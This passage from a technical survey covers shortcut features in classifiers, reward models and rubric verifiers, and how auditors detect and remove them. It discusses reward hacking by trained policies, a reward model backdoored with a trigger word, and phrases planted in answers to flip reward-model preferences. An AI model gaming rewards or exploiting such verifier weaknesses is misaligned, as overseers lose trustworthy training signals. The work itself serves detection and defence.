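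*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) tested a more basic skill, applying a written description. Fifteen crowd workers scored how well responses met objectives that an automated method had inferred, using a description of each objective, a rubric and examples. Over 400 judgements, their scores had a correlation of 0.497 with a model's scores. That is well above chance, but a reviewer who reads such a description would often disagree with the model about which responses fit it.

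### Older experiments on noticing errors

The largest experiments predate current language models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the model's weights. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

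The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, because the two extra bathrooms added almost as much as the whole floor area. Anyone who saw the weights could have worked out that the price was too high.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw a two-feature model and its weights were the best at predicting its output. But on the invented apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. The second experiment, with 750 participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. Neither experiment found a significant difference in how far people departed from the model's price on a less extreme apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

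In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 participants, the disadvantage returned, except among people who also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people too much to take in, so they didn't notice that the apartment was unusual.

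This is evidence against showing weights to people who process one case after another, such as staff who handle the outputs a verifier has flagged. It is weaker evidence about auditors, because the participants were members of the public who estimated prices and were not asked to look for faults in the model. The researchers did look for a fault, and found one by reading the weights. They saw that the model overvalued bathrooms and chose the unusual apartments for that reason. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model.

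### Finding a shortcut without knowing what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a task closer to an auditor's. They planted shortcuts in image data, such as a text tag on all training images of one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the shortcut to other images switched the model's answer to that class more than 85% of the time. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Half the participants knew the model might rely on a planted signal.

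Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or none. SmoothGrad highlights influential parts of an image. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses to test. Influence functions list the training examples that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median rating, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
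|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the defective model. People shown SmoothGrad or TCAV rated it lower than the sound model, but their median rating was still 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. A warning without an explanation did not help.

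TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks to test. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only legitimate medical concepts on a model that relied on a tag, the results looked much like those for a sound model. Highlighting raises false alarms instead. On hand X-rays, they scored how closely the highlighted area matched the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. Depending on the method, the scores were 0.65 to 0.81 for models that used the tag, but still 0.46 to 0.61 for models that did not.

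A readable verifier shouldn't have this second problem, because a feature with a weight of zero contributes nothing. The first problem is more likely to carry over. A feature list names the possible shortcut for the reviewer, which TCAV doesn't do, but a reviewer who doesn't know that people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones may see nothing odd in a feature about sentence rhythm. Researchers also disagree about how poor post hoc explanations are. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare them and argues that some may reveal unknown shortcuts.

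Evidence from text classifiers is more encouraging. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) studied small neural networks with 30 features each. Each feature was displayed as a cloud of the phrases that activated it most strongly, and ten crowd workers said which class, if any, the phrases suggested. For example, if workers said a cloud was partly positive but the network used that feature as evidence for a negative restaurant review, the feature got a low score.

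The researchers could then disable features that the workers considered irrelevant or that pointed the wrong way, and retrain the last layer. They report that this improved classifiers that were trained on biased data or tested on data unlike their training data.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues made the task easy. There were only 30 features, and workers didn't have to spot shortcuts themselves, because the method found them by comparing the workers' answers with the network's weights. It would catch a feature that has nothing to do with its class, but would probably miss one that looks relevant, such as the negation words in TruthfulQA.

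### The audit of a peer-review detector

Dugan and colleagues audited their own detector, built from sparse autoencoder features, which distinguishes human-written from machine-written peer reviews. Their benchmark has 106,413 human-written reviews for the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR from 2016 to 2024, along with machine-written counterparts. They trained separate detectors to recognise reviews by GPT-4o and by Llama 3.1 70B.

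All the trained classifiers were nearly perfect. Even the hand-built linguistic features that had done badly on general text reached an AUROC that rounds to 1.00. The researchers took these scores as a sign that something in the dataset made the task artificially easy, and then turned to the feature list to find the cause. High scores from a surface-only baseline would have raised the same suspicion.

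The table shows some of the strongest features. Influence is the average change a feature causes in z, the total before conversion to a probability. Features with positive influence push the verdict towards "machine".

| Feature description | Detector or direction | Influence | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asking for more information or clarification | GPT-4o | +1.002 | 1,400 | 79,922 |
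| Double colons after bold section headings | GPT-4o | +0.672 | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | +0.993 | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Opening square bracket in lists or strings | Llama | +0.610 | 7 | 22,541 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | Human | −0.919 | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| Closing bracket followed by a full stop | Human | −0.745 | 45,779 | 30 |

A reviewer who ranked features by influence would find different ones from a reviewer who ranked them by counts. Double colons almost never occur in human reviews, yet they influence the GPT-4o detector less than requests for clarification do. The two formatting marks in the table look most like traces of how the data were constructed, and a reviewer who read only each detector's strongest feature would miss them.

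Their test of rewriting texts to remove one described property at a time gives the list some support. Across the peer-review detectors, the rank correlation between a feature's reported influence and the change in the score was 0.69 to 0.81, and 89% to 99% of features moved the score in the expected direction. On general text, the correlation was only 0.36 to 0.62, and the rewriting was less precise. For one detector, it shifted the targeted feature by 0.25 on a normalised scale and the other features by 0.22, so the test could hardly isolate the targeted feature.

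Reviewers who find that a detector relies on double colons still have to decide whether it should. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that one could reasonably call such features spurious, and they cite Kantamneni and colleagues as recommending the removal of all formatting features. Dugan and colleagues don't go that far, because a formatting habit that persists in machine-written text across contexts is real evidence of who wrote it. They would let whoever runs the detector decide on each feature separately.

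This is a sound argument for detectors of machine-written text, which judge authorship, but it wouldn't justify using double colons in a verifier that judges whether a review is correct. Even for authorship, the habit has to persist, and we can't tell from the counts whether it will. GPT-4o may format reviews this way whenever someone asks for one, or the prompts used to build the benchmark may have encouraged it. The benchmark also contains reviews by Qwen, Claude and Gemini models, so an auditor could check whether they share the habit. But if all the models received the same prompts, even a shared habit might disappear when a reviewer writes a different prompt.

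### Comparing weights as each dataset is held out

If a verifier's training data comes from several collections, a program can look for features that depend on one of them. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) does this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. These classifiers judge a language model's input rather than its output, but their training data has the same problem. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so any feature that identifies one of these sources also predicts the label.

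A logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. For three other models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

To find the features responsible, Fomin trained the classifier on sparse autoencoder features and calculated how much of each feature's weight survives:

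r = min over i of (w without dataset i / w with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 with all the data. Leaving out one dataset at a time barely changes the weight in most cases, but leaving out one particular dataset lowers it to 0.2. The feature's retention r is then 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A negative r means the weight changed sign. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if r is below 0.5, which was true of 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%). For Gemma 3 27B, the share was 44%.

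A reviewer who compared how often each feature was active on malicious and benign prompts would have passed some of these features. Six of the 14 were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, which looks like a good sign, but one of those six kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was missing. A lopsided count can reassure or alarm a reviewer, depending on what else the reviewer knows. The double colons in the peer reviews, for example, looked suspicious because of an extreme count.

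The measure depends heavily on its threshold, with the share of shortcuts among the top 50 features ranging from 14% to 56% as the threshold moves from 0.3 to 0.7. A legitimate feature will also fail if only one dataset contains the attack it detects, because leaving out that dataset removes every example the classifier could learn it from. A shortcut, meanwhile, survives each omission when datasets share a method of construction. One from HaluEval, for instance, could survive because HaluBench reuses many of HaluEval's examples.

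Low-retention features may not explain the fall in accuracy on new datasets either. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the fall.

Retention can also change what a reviewer sees. Fomin multiplies each feature's contribution to a verdict by r, which moves unstable features down the list. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 sampled prompts. Fomin leaves to future work whether the new lists help people understand verdicts better.

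### Proposing shortcuts and testing them with altered examples

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both the suspicion and the test. Their method needs no feature list, so it also works on opaque classifiers:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
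2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. The method checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
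5. The method measures how far the classifier's probability for the label falls.

Their main test case is MNLI, a dataset in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, the word "never" is a known clue to contradiction and multiplies the odds of that label by 2.86. In a hypothetical example, "The shop is never open after six" follows from "The shop closes at six every day", but a classifier that relies on "never" might give contradiction a probability of 0.60. If the probability falls to 0.35 when "never open" is replaced with "shut", the word "never" accounts for the difference of 0.25, because the meaning has not changed.

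The method selected ten patterns from MNLI, including several kinds of word overlap between the sentences. BERT, a widely used older language model, relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa on six. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of contradiction were about 10 times as high, but neither model relied on this pattern. A reviewer who looked only at the data would have ranked it near the top.

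On two sets of film reviews, the method tested 13 words or phrases that strongly predicted the label and found that BERT relied on none of them. This is the desired result, because a classifier that relies on a review's meaning should give the same verdict when a rewrite removes a word of praise but keeps the praise. Researchers dispute whether words like "amazing" are shortcuts, and the test offers a practical way to handle them by checking whether a classifier responds to the word or to what it conveys. However, the result comes from a single training run per dataset.

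The same approach could settle the doubt about DISTINCT in TraceSQL. In many queries, GROUP BY can replace DISTINCT without changing the rows returned, so a verifier that scores the two versions differently is responding to the wording.

Ravuru and Srivastava had 100 of the accepted rewrites checked, and 94 kept the original label. But a rewrite may change more than the pattern, and it often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect can exceed what any one of them contributes. The test also shows only that a classifier uses a pattern, not that using it is a mistake. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the ten patterns that BERT and RoBERTa relied on included derogatory language, which most moderators would consider relevant to toxicity.

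#### Using the patterns to correct a classifier

Because the patterns are programs, developers can run them on the whole training set and use the results to rebalance training. On MNLI, the most successful method trained a small model on the patterns alone, trained the main classifier to learn what the small model could not capture, and gave extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test in which word overlap is misleading, rose from about 52% to 65%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. RoBERTa started at 74% on HANS and gained only 4 points.

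On CivilComments, methods are judged by their accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, which combine the two labels with eight identities that a comment may mention, such as religions. Retraining only the last layer, on data balanced so that each pattern occurred equally often with each label, worked best. It raised BERT's accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work had reached 70.1% using groups that people had labelled by hand.

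To test whether the language model's proposals mattered, Ravuru and Srivastava replaced them with the single words that best predicted the label. These words were all insults and pointed to none of the eight identities, while the proposed patterns covered six (all except male and female). With the same statistical filter and retraining, the single words raised the worst group to 68.2%. Under a different correction method, though, the single words did better than the proposed patterns (69.3% against 66.0%), so a correct list of shortcuts does not guarantee the best repair.

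#### Patterns in reward-model data

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first two steps to RewardBench2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better answer. They examined its six parts separately:

| Part | Patterns that predict which answer is better |
|---|---|
| Focus | Mostly length and formatting, which mark the rejected answers |
| Safety | Refusals, above all apologetic ones |
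| Ties | Length |
| Mathematics | An opening in the style of a teacher |
| Factuality | Headings |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates |

They did not test a reward model, so we don't know whether any reward model relies on these patterns. RewardBench2 is also a test set, so the patterns would inflate the score of a reward model with a matching bias, but that wouldn't show that the model learned the bias from RewardBench2.

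Apologetic refusals had the strongest association, with odds 161 times as high, and they predicted the label correctly every time they occurred. If they are the preferred answers, as seems likely, many are probably preferred because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. The rewriting test, or a test on harmless requests where an apology is out of place, could show whether a reward model has learned to favor refusals of dangerous requests or merely apologies.

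Ravuru and Srivastava also point out that they cannot tell whether the last part of the benchmark, where the method found no patterns, is clean or has shortcuts of a kind that their programs miss. The method can find only what a short program can express, which excludes topic, style and other properties that depend on meaning.

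## Removing a suspect feature and checking what remains

Deleting a suspect feature from a readable verifier looks easy, because every feature has a name. But the information in that feature can often reach the score by another path. Developers have three ways to remove it:

- They can blank it, which means keeping the fitted verifier and setting the feature to a neutral value. The change in accuracy measures how much this particular verifier depends on the feature.
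- They can retrain without it. The new accuracy measures how well the remaining features predict the label.
- They can remove everything computed from the same source and then retrain. If the suspect is word count, character count goes too.

All three leave the examples in place, unlike pruning a benchmark.

### A worked example

Suppose a verifier has three yes-or-no features, and half of the answers it checks are correct. A trace of how the dataset was built matches the label 95% of the time. A proxy feature matches the trace 90% of the time. A sound feature, which tests something relevant, is right 70% of the time. The errors of the three features are independent.

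In a logistic regression, the trace moves z up or down by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and the sound feature moves it by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The proxy gets a weight of zero because it adds no information once the trace is known. When the trace and the sound feature disagree, the verifier follows the trace, so it is right 95% of the time.

If the developers retrain without the trace, the proxy becomes useful. It is right when the trace is right and the proxy matches it, or when the trace is wrong and the proxy differs from it:

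0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

The proxy now changes z by 1.82, still more than the sound feature does, so the retrained verifier is right 86% of the time. The table compares this accuracy with accuracy on new data where the trace no longer follows the label.

| Removal | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 50% |
| Trace blanked | 70% | 70% |
| Retrained without the trace | 86% | 50% |
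| Retrained without the trace and the proxy | 70% | 70% |

A drop in benchmark accuracy after a suspect feature is removed does not show that the shortcut is gone. When developers retrain the verifier without the trace, its accuracy falls by nine points, but every verdict still follows the shortcut. On the new data, the verifier does no better than guessing, while the sound feature alone would reach 70%.

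Blanking worked here only because the proxy had no weight. Many fitting procedures penalise large weights, which can spread a shortcut over several overlapping features. Blanking one of those features leaves the others in place.

The surest check is to test on data where the trace does not vary with the label. Without such data, developers can check whether the remaining features predict the removed one. They should do this separately for correct and incorrect answers, because any two features that track the label will also track each other. Among correct answers, a proxy still varies with the trace, but a sound feature does not.

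### Two hundred phrases in a legal classifier

A study of court decisions offers a real-world analogue, although its classifier predicts legal outcomes instead of checking a language model's answers. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which settles disputes between workers and employers. The classifier predicts whether a claim succeeded, failed or ended in some other way. It reads a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, both drawn from the published judgment. The tribunal wrote the judgment after reaching its decision, so the summary can reveal the outcome.

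The most accurate readable classifier used 5,000 three-word phrases as features. The researchers asked DeepSeek, a language model, to pick out the phrases that reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to", and it marked 200. The table gives the macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. This score combines precision and recall for each outcome, then averages the results.

| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
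| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| 200 phrases blanked at test time | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |
| Trained on the 200 phrases alone | 56.07 |

The 200 phrases alone do nearly as well as the full set, and better than doctoral students in employment law, who scored about 51 with the same summaries. Yet blanking out the phrases lowers the classifier's score by only 1.42 points, and retraining recovers more than half of that. Watson and colleagues conclude that the classifier can still extract genuine legal signals without the shortcuts.

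The figures would be the same if the other 4,800 phrases included proxies for the deleted ones. They come from the same summaries, and a judge who has rejected a claim may describe all the evidence less favourably. Phrases also overlap. If "claimant failed to" and "failed to show" were both features, deleting the first would still leave the second to match a summary containing "claimant failed to show".

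The list of 200 is uncertain. A law professor and a doctoral student each judged 30 phrases, of which DeepSeek had marked 20 as revealing. They agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the student on 67% and with the professor on 53%, but calling all 30 phrases revealing would also have matched DeepSeek on 67%. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common wage claim, which a worker would make before any hearing.

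Documents written before the decision would give a better test, but they are rarely public. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights in which performance fell when researchers used such documents. They point out that these documents may also lack relevant facts, so the drop does not measure only the effect of removing the shortcut.

### People who switch features off

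In two older experiments, people chose which features to remove. In 2020, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues worked with classifiers that had 30 features each. They disabled the features that crowd workers had rejected, then refitted the output layer on the original data.

| Task | Features disabled, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | 11.3 | Gender gap in false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149 |
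| Abusive or acceptable comment | 12 | Gender bias rose, both on similar data and on a second collection |
| Christianity or atheism, from newsgroup posts | 14.3 | Macro-F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar posts, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages |

The newsgroup result is what we would hope to see after a successful removal. The classifier had learned the names of frequent posters, such as Keith, and these names helped it classify newsgroup posts but not web pages.

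The abuse classifier got worse because many of its features mixed a shortcut with relevant content. Some responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. Workers kept these features because they detect abuse. Refitting may then have given them more weight, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

A single annotator then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, even those that also detected abuse. This removed 18 of the 30 features and reduced three of the four bias measures, while the fourth stayed about the same. Macro-F1 fell by 4% on one collection and 1% on the other. The same policy reduced bias further in the biography task, where macro-F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.933.

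#### Narrower features

Sparse autoencoders can separate some of these mixtures. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession both predict these labels perfectly, so label statistics can't be used to determine which one the classifier should use.

The SHIFT method identified 67 autoencoder features that influenced the classifier's verdict. The researchers read each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

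| Classifier | Verdict matches profession | Verdict matches gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features blanked | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features blanked, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A verdict unrelated to gender would match it 50% of the time, so blanking removed most of the shortcut. The effect of retraining is more surprising. The classifier did not go back to using gender, even though doing so would still have helped it fit the biased data. This is probably because gender affected the verdict almost entirely through the 55 features. Blanking them corresponds to removing both the proxy and the trace in the worked example.

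Reading the features also worked at least as well as using labels. When the researchers instead blanked the 55 features that most affected how well the classifier predicted gender on the balanced data, accuracy on the worst group reached only 62.9%. But they already knew the shortcut was gender, which is easy to recognise in a list of features. The model also had only 70 million parameters. And their autoencoders did not reproduce 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, so the researchers could not have seen or removed a shortcut in that remainder.

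*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with autoencoders specialised for one subject area and reported that the edits worked better. It selected features by their measured effect on gender accuracy, so the result shows that better features were available but doesn't show that a reviewer would have picked them.

### Editing reward models

Reward models can have many overlapping features, and a feature that helps detect quality in one answer may reward padding in another. Three recent methods use sparse autoencoders to find suspect features and change how those features affect the reward.

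#### Averaging over a feature

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) edited reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. One of these models gave a score of 0.973 to a step in which x was both at least 5 and at most −5. The researchers labelled wrong steps that had high scores, and looked for features whose average strength differed between these steps and all others.

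They then averaged the score over the values the feature could take, weighted by how common each value is:

adjusted score = Σ score(step, feature set to v) × share of steps with value v

Suppose 20% of steps have a stylistic feature, and a particular step would score 0.9 with it and 0.6 without it. The adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, whether or not the step has the feature. Having the feature therefore doesn't raise the step's adjusted score, provided no other feature carries the same information.

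The researchers used the adjusted scores to choose between candidate steps. Averaged over six combinations of reward model and language model, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on easier school problems. But the scores of wrong steps that the reward model had rated highly fell by only about 0.04 on average. A fall of that size would still leave the impossible step above with a score of 0.93. The adjustment can change the choice between two close candidates, but it does not enable the reward model to detect such errors.

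#### Removing features and penalising them

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that had learned to exploit its reward model. They compared its answers with those of the policy before training and fitted a new reward model to explain the difference. They then used an autoencoder to split this reward into contributions from separate features. They treated a feature as suspect if its average contribution on known examples of reward hacking was more than two standard deviations above normal.

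This test found 22 suspect features for a policy that had learned to write long answers. Eight responded to verbose elaboration, six to restatement, five to unnecessary caveats and three to padding with lists. Deleting only the most influential feature would have left 21 others that reward length.

The researchers retrained a policy in an experiment with two rewards, one that the policy had learned to exploit and one that they treated as the truth. The gap between the two rewards measures how much the policy exploits the first.

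| Reward used in training | True reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| Reconstructed reward without the suspect features | 4.21 | 0.62 |
| Reconstructed reward with a penalty on the suspect features | 4.38 | 0.41 |

Removing the suspect features left a third of the gap. Other features may still have rewarded the same behaviour, and the training method penalised the policy for moving far from its starting point, which already exploited the reward. Penalising the suspect features works against both causes, because the old behaviour then lowers the reward.

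The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them requires some idea of what the hacking looks like, so the method is of limited use against a shortcut that nobody expects.

#### Features that reveal a problem but do not fix it

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether small changes to a pair of answers can make a reward model prefer the worse one. In some tests, GPT-4o paraphrased both answers. In others, the researchers added phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse answer and a warning to the better one. They also studied a model trained to reverse its preferences when the prompt contains a trigger word.

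The researchers tried two repairs. The first suppressed the autoencoder features that were more active on altered text. The second used a small trained correction that raises or lowers the reward depending on all the autoencoder features. The table shows how many reversed preferences each repair corrected on a dataset about harmless answers.

| Reward model | Change to the text | Features suppressed | Learned correction |
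|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Paraphrase | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Added phrases | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | Paraphrase | 44.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | Added phrases | 60.5% | 95.2% |
| Poisoned 7B model | Trigger word | 95.1% | 21.3% |

Suppressing the suspect features works well against the trigger word, which activates a few features strongly. It works less well against paraphrasing, which has a more diffuse effect. A classifier using the Llama model's autoencoder features distinguished paraphrased pairs from original ones with 94.6% accuracy, but suppressing the suspect features corrected fewer than a third of the reversed preferences.

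Suppression also damaged other abilities, reducing the Qwen model's accuracy on RewardBench2 from 83.0% to below 60%. The learned correction left that accuracy almost unchanged, but it adds another set of weights over thousands of features and depends on examples of the change it has to resist.

### Named features that carry unnamed information

The proxies discussed so far are separate features that a reviewer could find in a list. The values of a feature that looks legitimate can also encode a shortcut. Researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, neural networks that first estimate a set of named concepts and then predict the label from those estimates.

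Suppose a verifier's network scores the concept "cites a source" at 0.91 for short answers with a citation and 0.97 for long ones. Both values mean yes, but the final classifier can infer the answer's length from the difference. If the developers delete the word-count feature and retrain, the classifier can still use length through the citation feature, a problem researchers call leakage.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the concepts had no relation to the label. A classifier that received fractional concept values still predicted the label with high accuracy. When the values were rounded to yes or no, its accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected with unrelated concepts.

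*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage does not directly affect performance, which makes it hard to notice. To test for leakage, the paper ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, then predicts the label from the most weakly correlated ones. If the network's estimates of these concepts predict the label better than the true values do, the estimates are leaking.

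*CBM-Bench* (2026) uses a score for each concept:

leakage = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

Here ĉ is the network's estimate of the concept, c is its true value and y is the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. Suppose both labels are equally common and the true concept matches the label 60% of the time. Knowing the true concept then removes about 3% of the uncertainty about the label. If the network's yes-or-no estimate matches the label 80% of the time, knowing the estimate removes about 28%, so the leakage is 0.25.

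*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed leakage scores for four kinds of concept model. A standard model scored 0.052, two variants scored 0.098 and 0.108, and a fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002. ECBM's concepts leak almost nothing because it predicts the label from the image instead of from them. A reviewer who relied on the leakage score alone would therefore favour the model whose concepts explain its verdicts least. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also counts bypassing the concepts as a form of leakage, but warns that preventing this can substantially reduce accuracy.

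Another test needs no list of true values for the final comparison. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training examples, so they no longer match their examples, and retrains the model. If the model still predicts the label well, it must be using something other than the concepts' meaning. The paper's own model passed its leakage tests, while a model with continuous concept values and no human concept labels leaked strongly.

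Rounding every feature value to yes or no removes the most obvious way for extra information to leak through. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that leakage is then impossible, provided that the network learned the concepts separately from the final task. That condition matters when a language model supplies the feature values, because a model that judges an answer correct may be more likely to mark it as citing a source. Its mistakes would then carry information about the label, even after rounding. Comparing the model's values with careful human ones would reveal the problem.

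### Removal by name and removal by source

If a shortcut can move to another feature, developers need a record of where each feature's information came from. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on systems that build medical prediction models. The task is to predict at admission whether a patient will die in hospital. Length of stay predicts this well, but it is not yet known at admission.

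The researchers included three such columns in artificial records. A simple program that kept adding whichever feature most improved the validation AUROC chose all three in each of ten runs. The language model GPT-6-astra also chose at least one invalid feature in all ten runs when its instructions did not mention the time of prediction. It chose none in ten runs when the instructions specified prediction at admission.

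The researchers compared two ways of catching these features. One looks for forbidden names. The other uses provenance, a record of the columns from which each feature was computed. Each original column has an availability A of 1 if its value is known at admission and 0 if not, and a derived feature takes the lowest availability among its sources:

A(derived) = min A(source)

A risk score computed from age and length of stay therefore has an availability of 0, whatever its name. The check also rejects any derived feature without a declared source.

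| Change to the invalid columns | Caught by name | Caught by provenance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| Renamed with neutral codes | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Renamed to sound valid, such as "severity_index" | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Merged into a composite risk score | No | Yes |

Removing the features that the provenance check flagged and refitting the model lowered its AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) from 0.466 to 0.277. AUPRC reflects how many of the patients the model labels high-risk actually die. The apparent effect of removing features can depend on the measure. In real records of 430,731 hospital admissions, invalid features raised the AUPRC by 0.38 but the AUROC by only 0.07. Developers who checked only the AUROC after removing these features might think the model had hardly used them.

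The provenance check does not verify the record it receives. When the researchers falsely declared that an invalid feature came only from valid columns, the feature passed. The check also misses information that enters through undeclared processing, such as scaling each value by an average over all patients.

Developers of a verifier for language model outputs can remove every feature computed from a shortcut's source when that source is separate from the content being judged. For example, if the prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer, they can remove every feature computed from that part of the prompt. But length, negation and sentence rhythm come from the same text as the content the verifier has to judge, so removing every feature computed from that text would leave no verifier. A language-model judge also processes all of that text at once. Developers can still remove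 a whole block of features, such as every measure of length, but they then need test answers for which the shortcut predicts the wrong label to find out whether the remaining features have replaced it.

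## What happens when a model is trained against readable criteria

Rubrics are a good test of whether readability still helps when a policy trains against the verifier. Their criteria are ordinary sentences, so a reviewer can understand them without feature descriptions. Several 2026 studies trained policies against rubrics and measured what the policies learned.

### How criteria become a reward

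A rubric has d criteria with weights w₁ to w_d. For each criterion, a judge sets a mark g to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_d g_d) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d)

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The critical criterion has a weight of 5 and requires the answer to recognise an emergency and tell the user to call an ambulance. Five easy criteria have a weight of 2 each and cover things like mentioning rest or listing possible causes.

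| Criteria met | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The five easy ones | 10 of 15 | 0.67 |
| The critical one and one easy one | 7 of 15 | 0.47 |
| All six | 15 of 15 | 1.00 |

Most of the studies below train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If a group contains only the first two answers in the table, the one that never mentions an ambulance has an advantage of +1 and the other has −1. The policy therefore becomes more likely to leave out the ambulance, even though every criterion is clear and the judge applied them correctly.

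The rubric gives the best answer the highest reward, but the policy may rarely produce that answer. If it recognises the emergency one time in five, an attempt at that 5-point criterion earns 1 point on average, while an easy criterion that it can always meet earns 2. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, because easy criteria make up for a critical one that the answer misses.

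### Wrong marks and missing criteria

A policy can also gain reward because the judge marks criteria wrongly, or because the rubric doesn't cover some kinds of bad answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small language model, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric.

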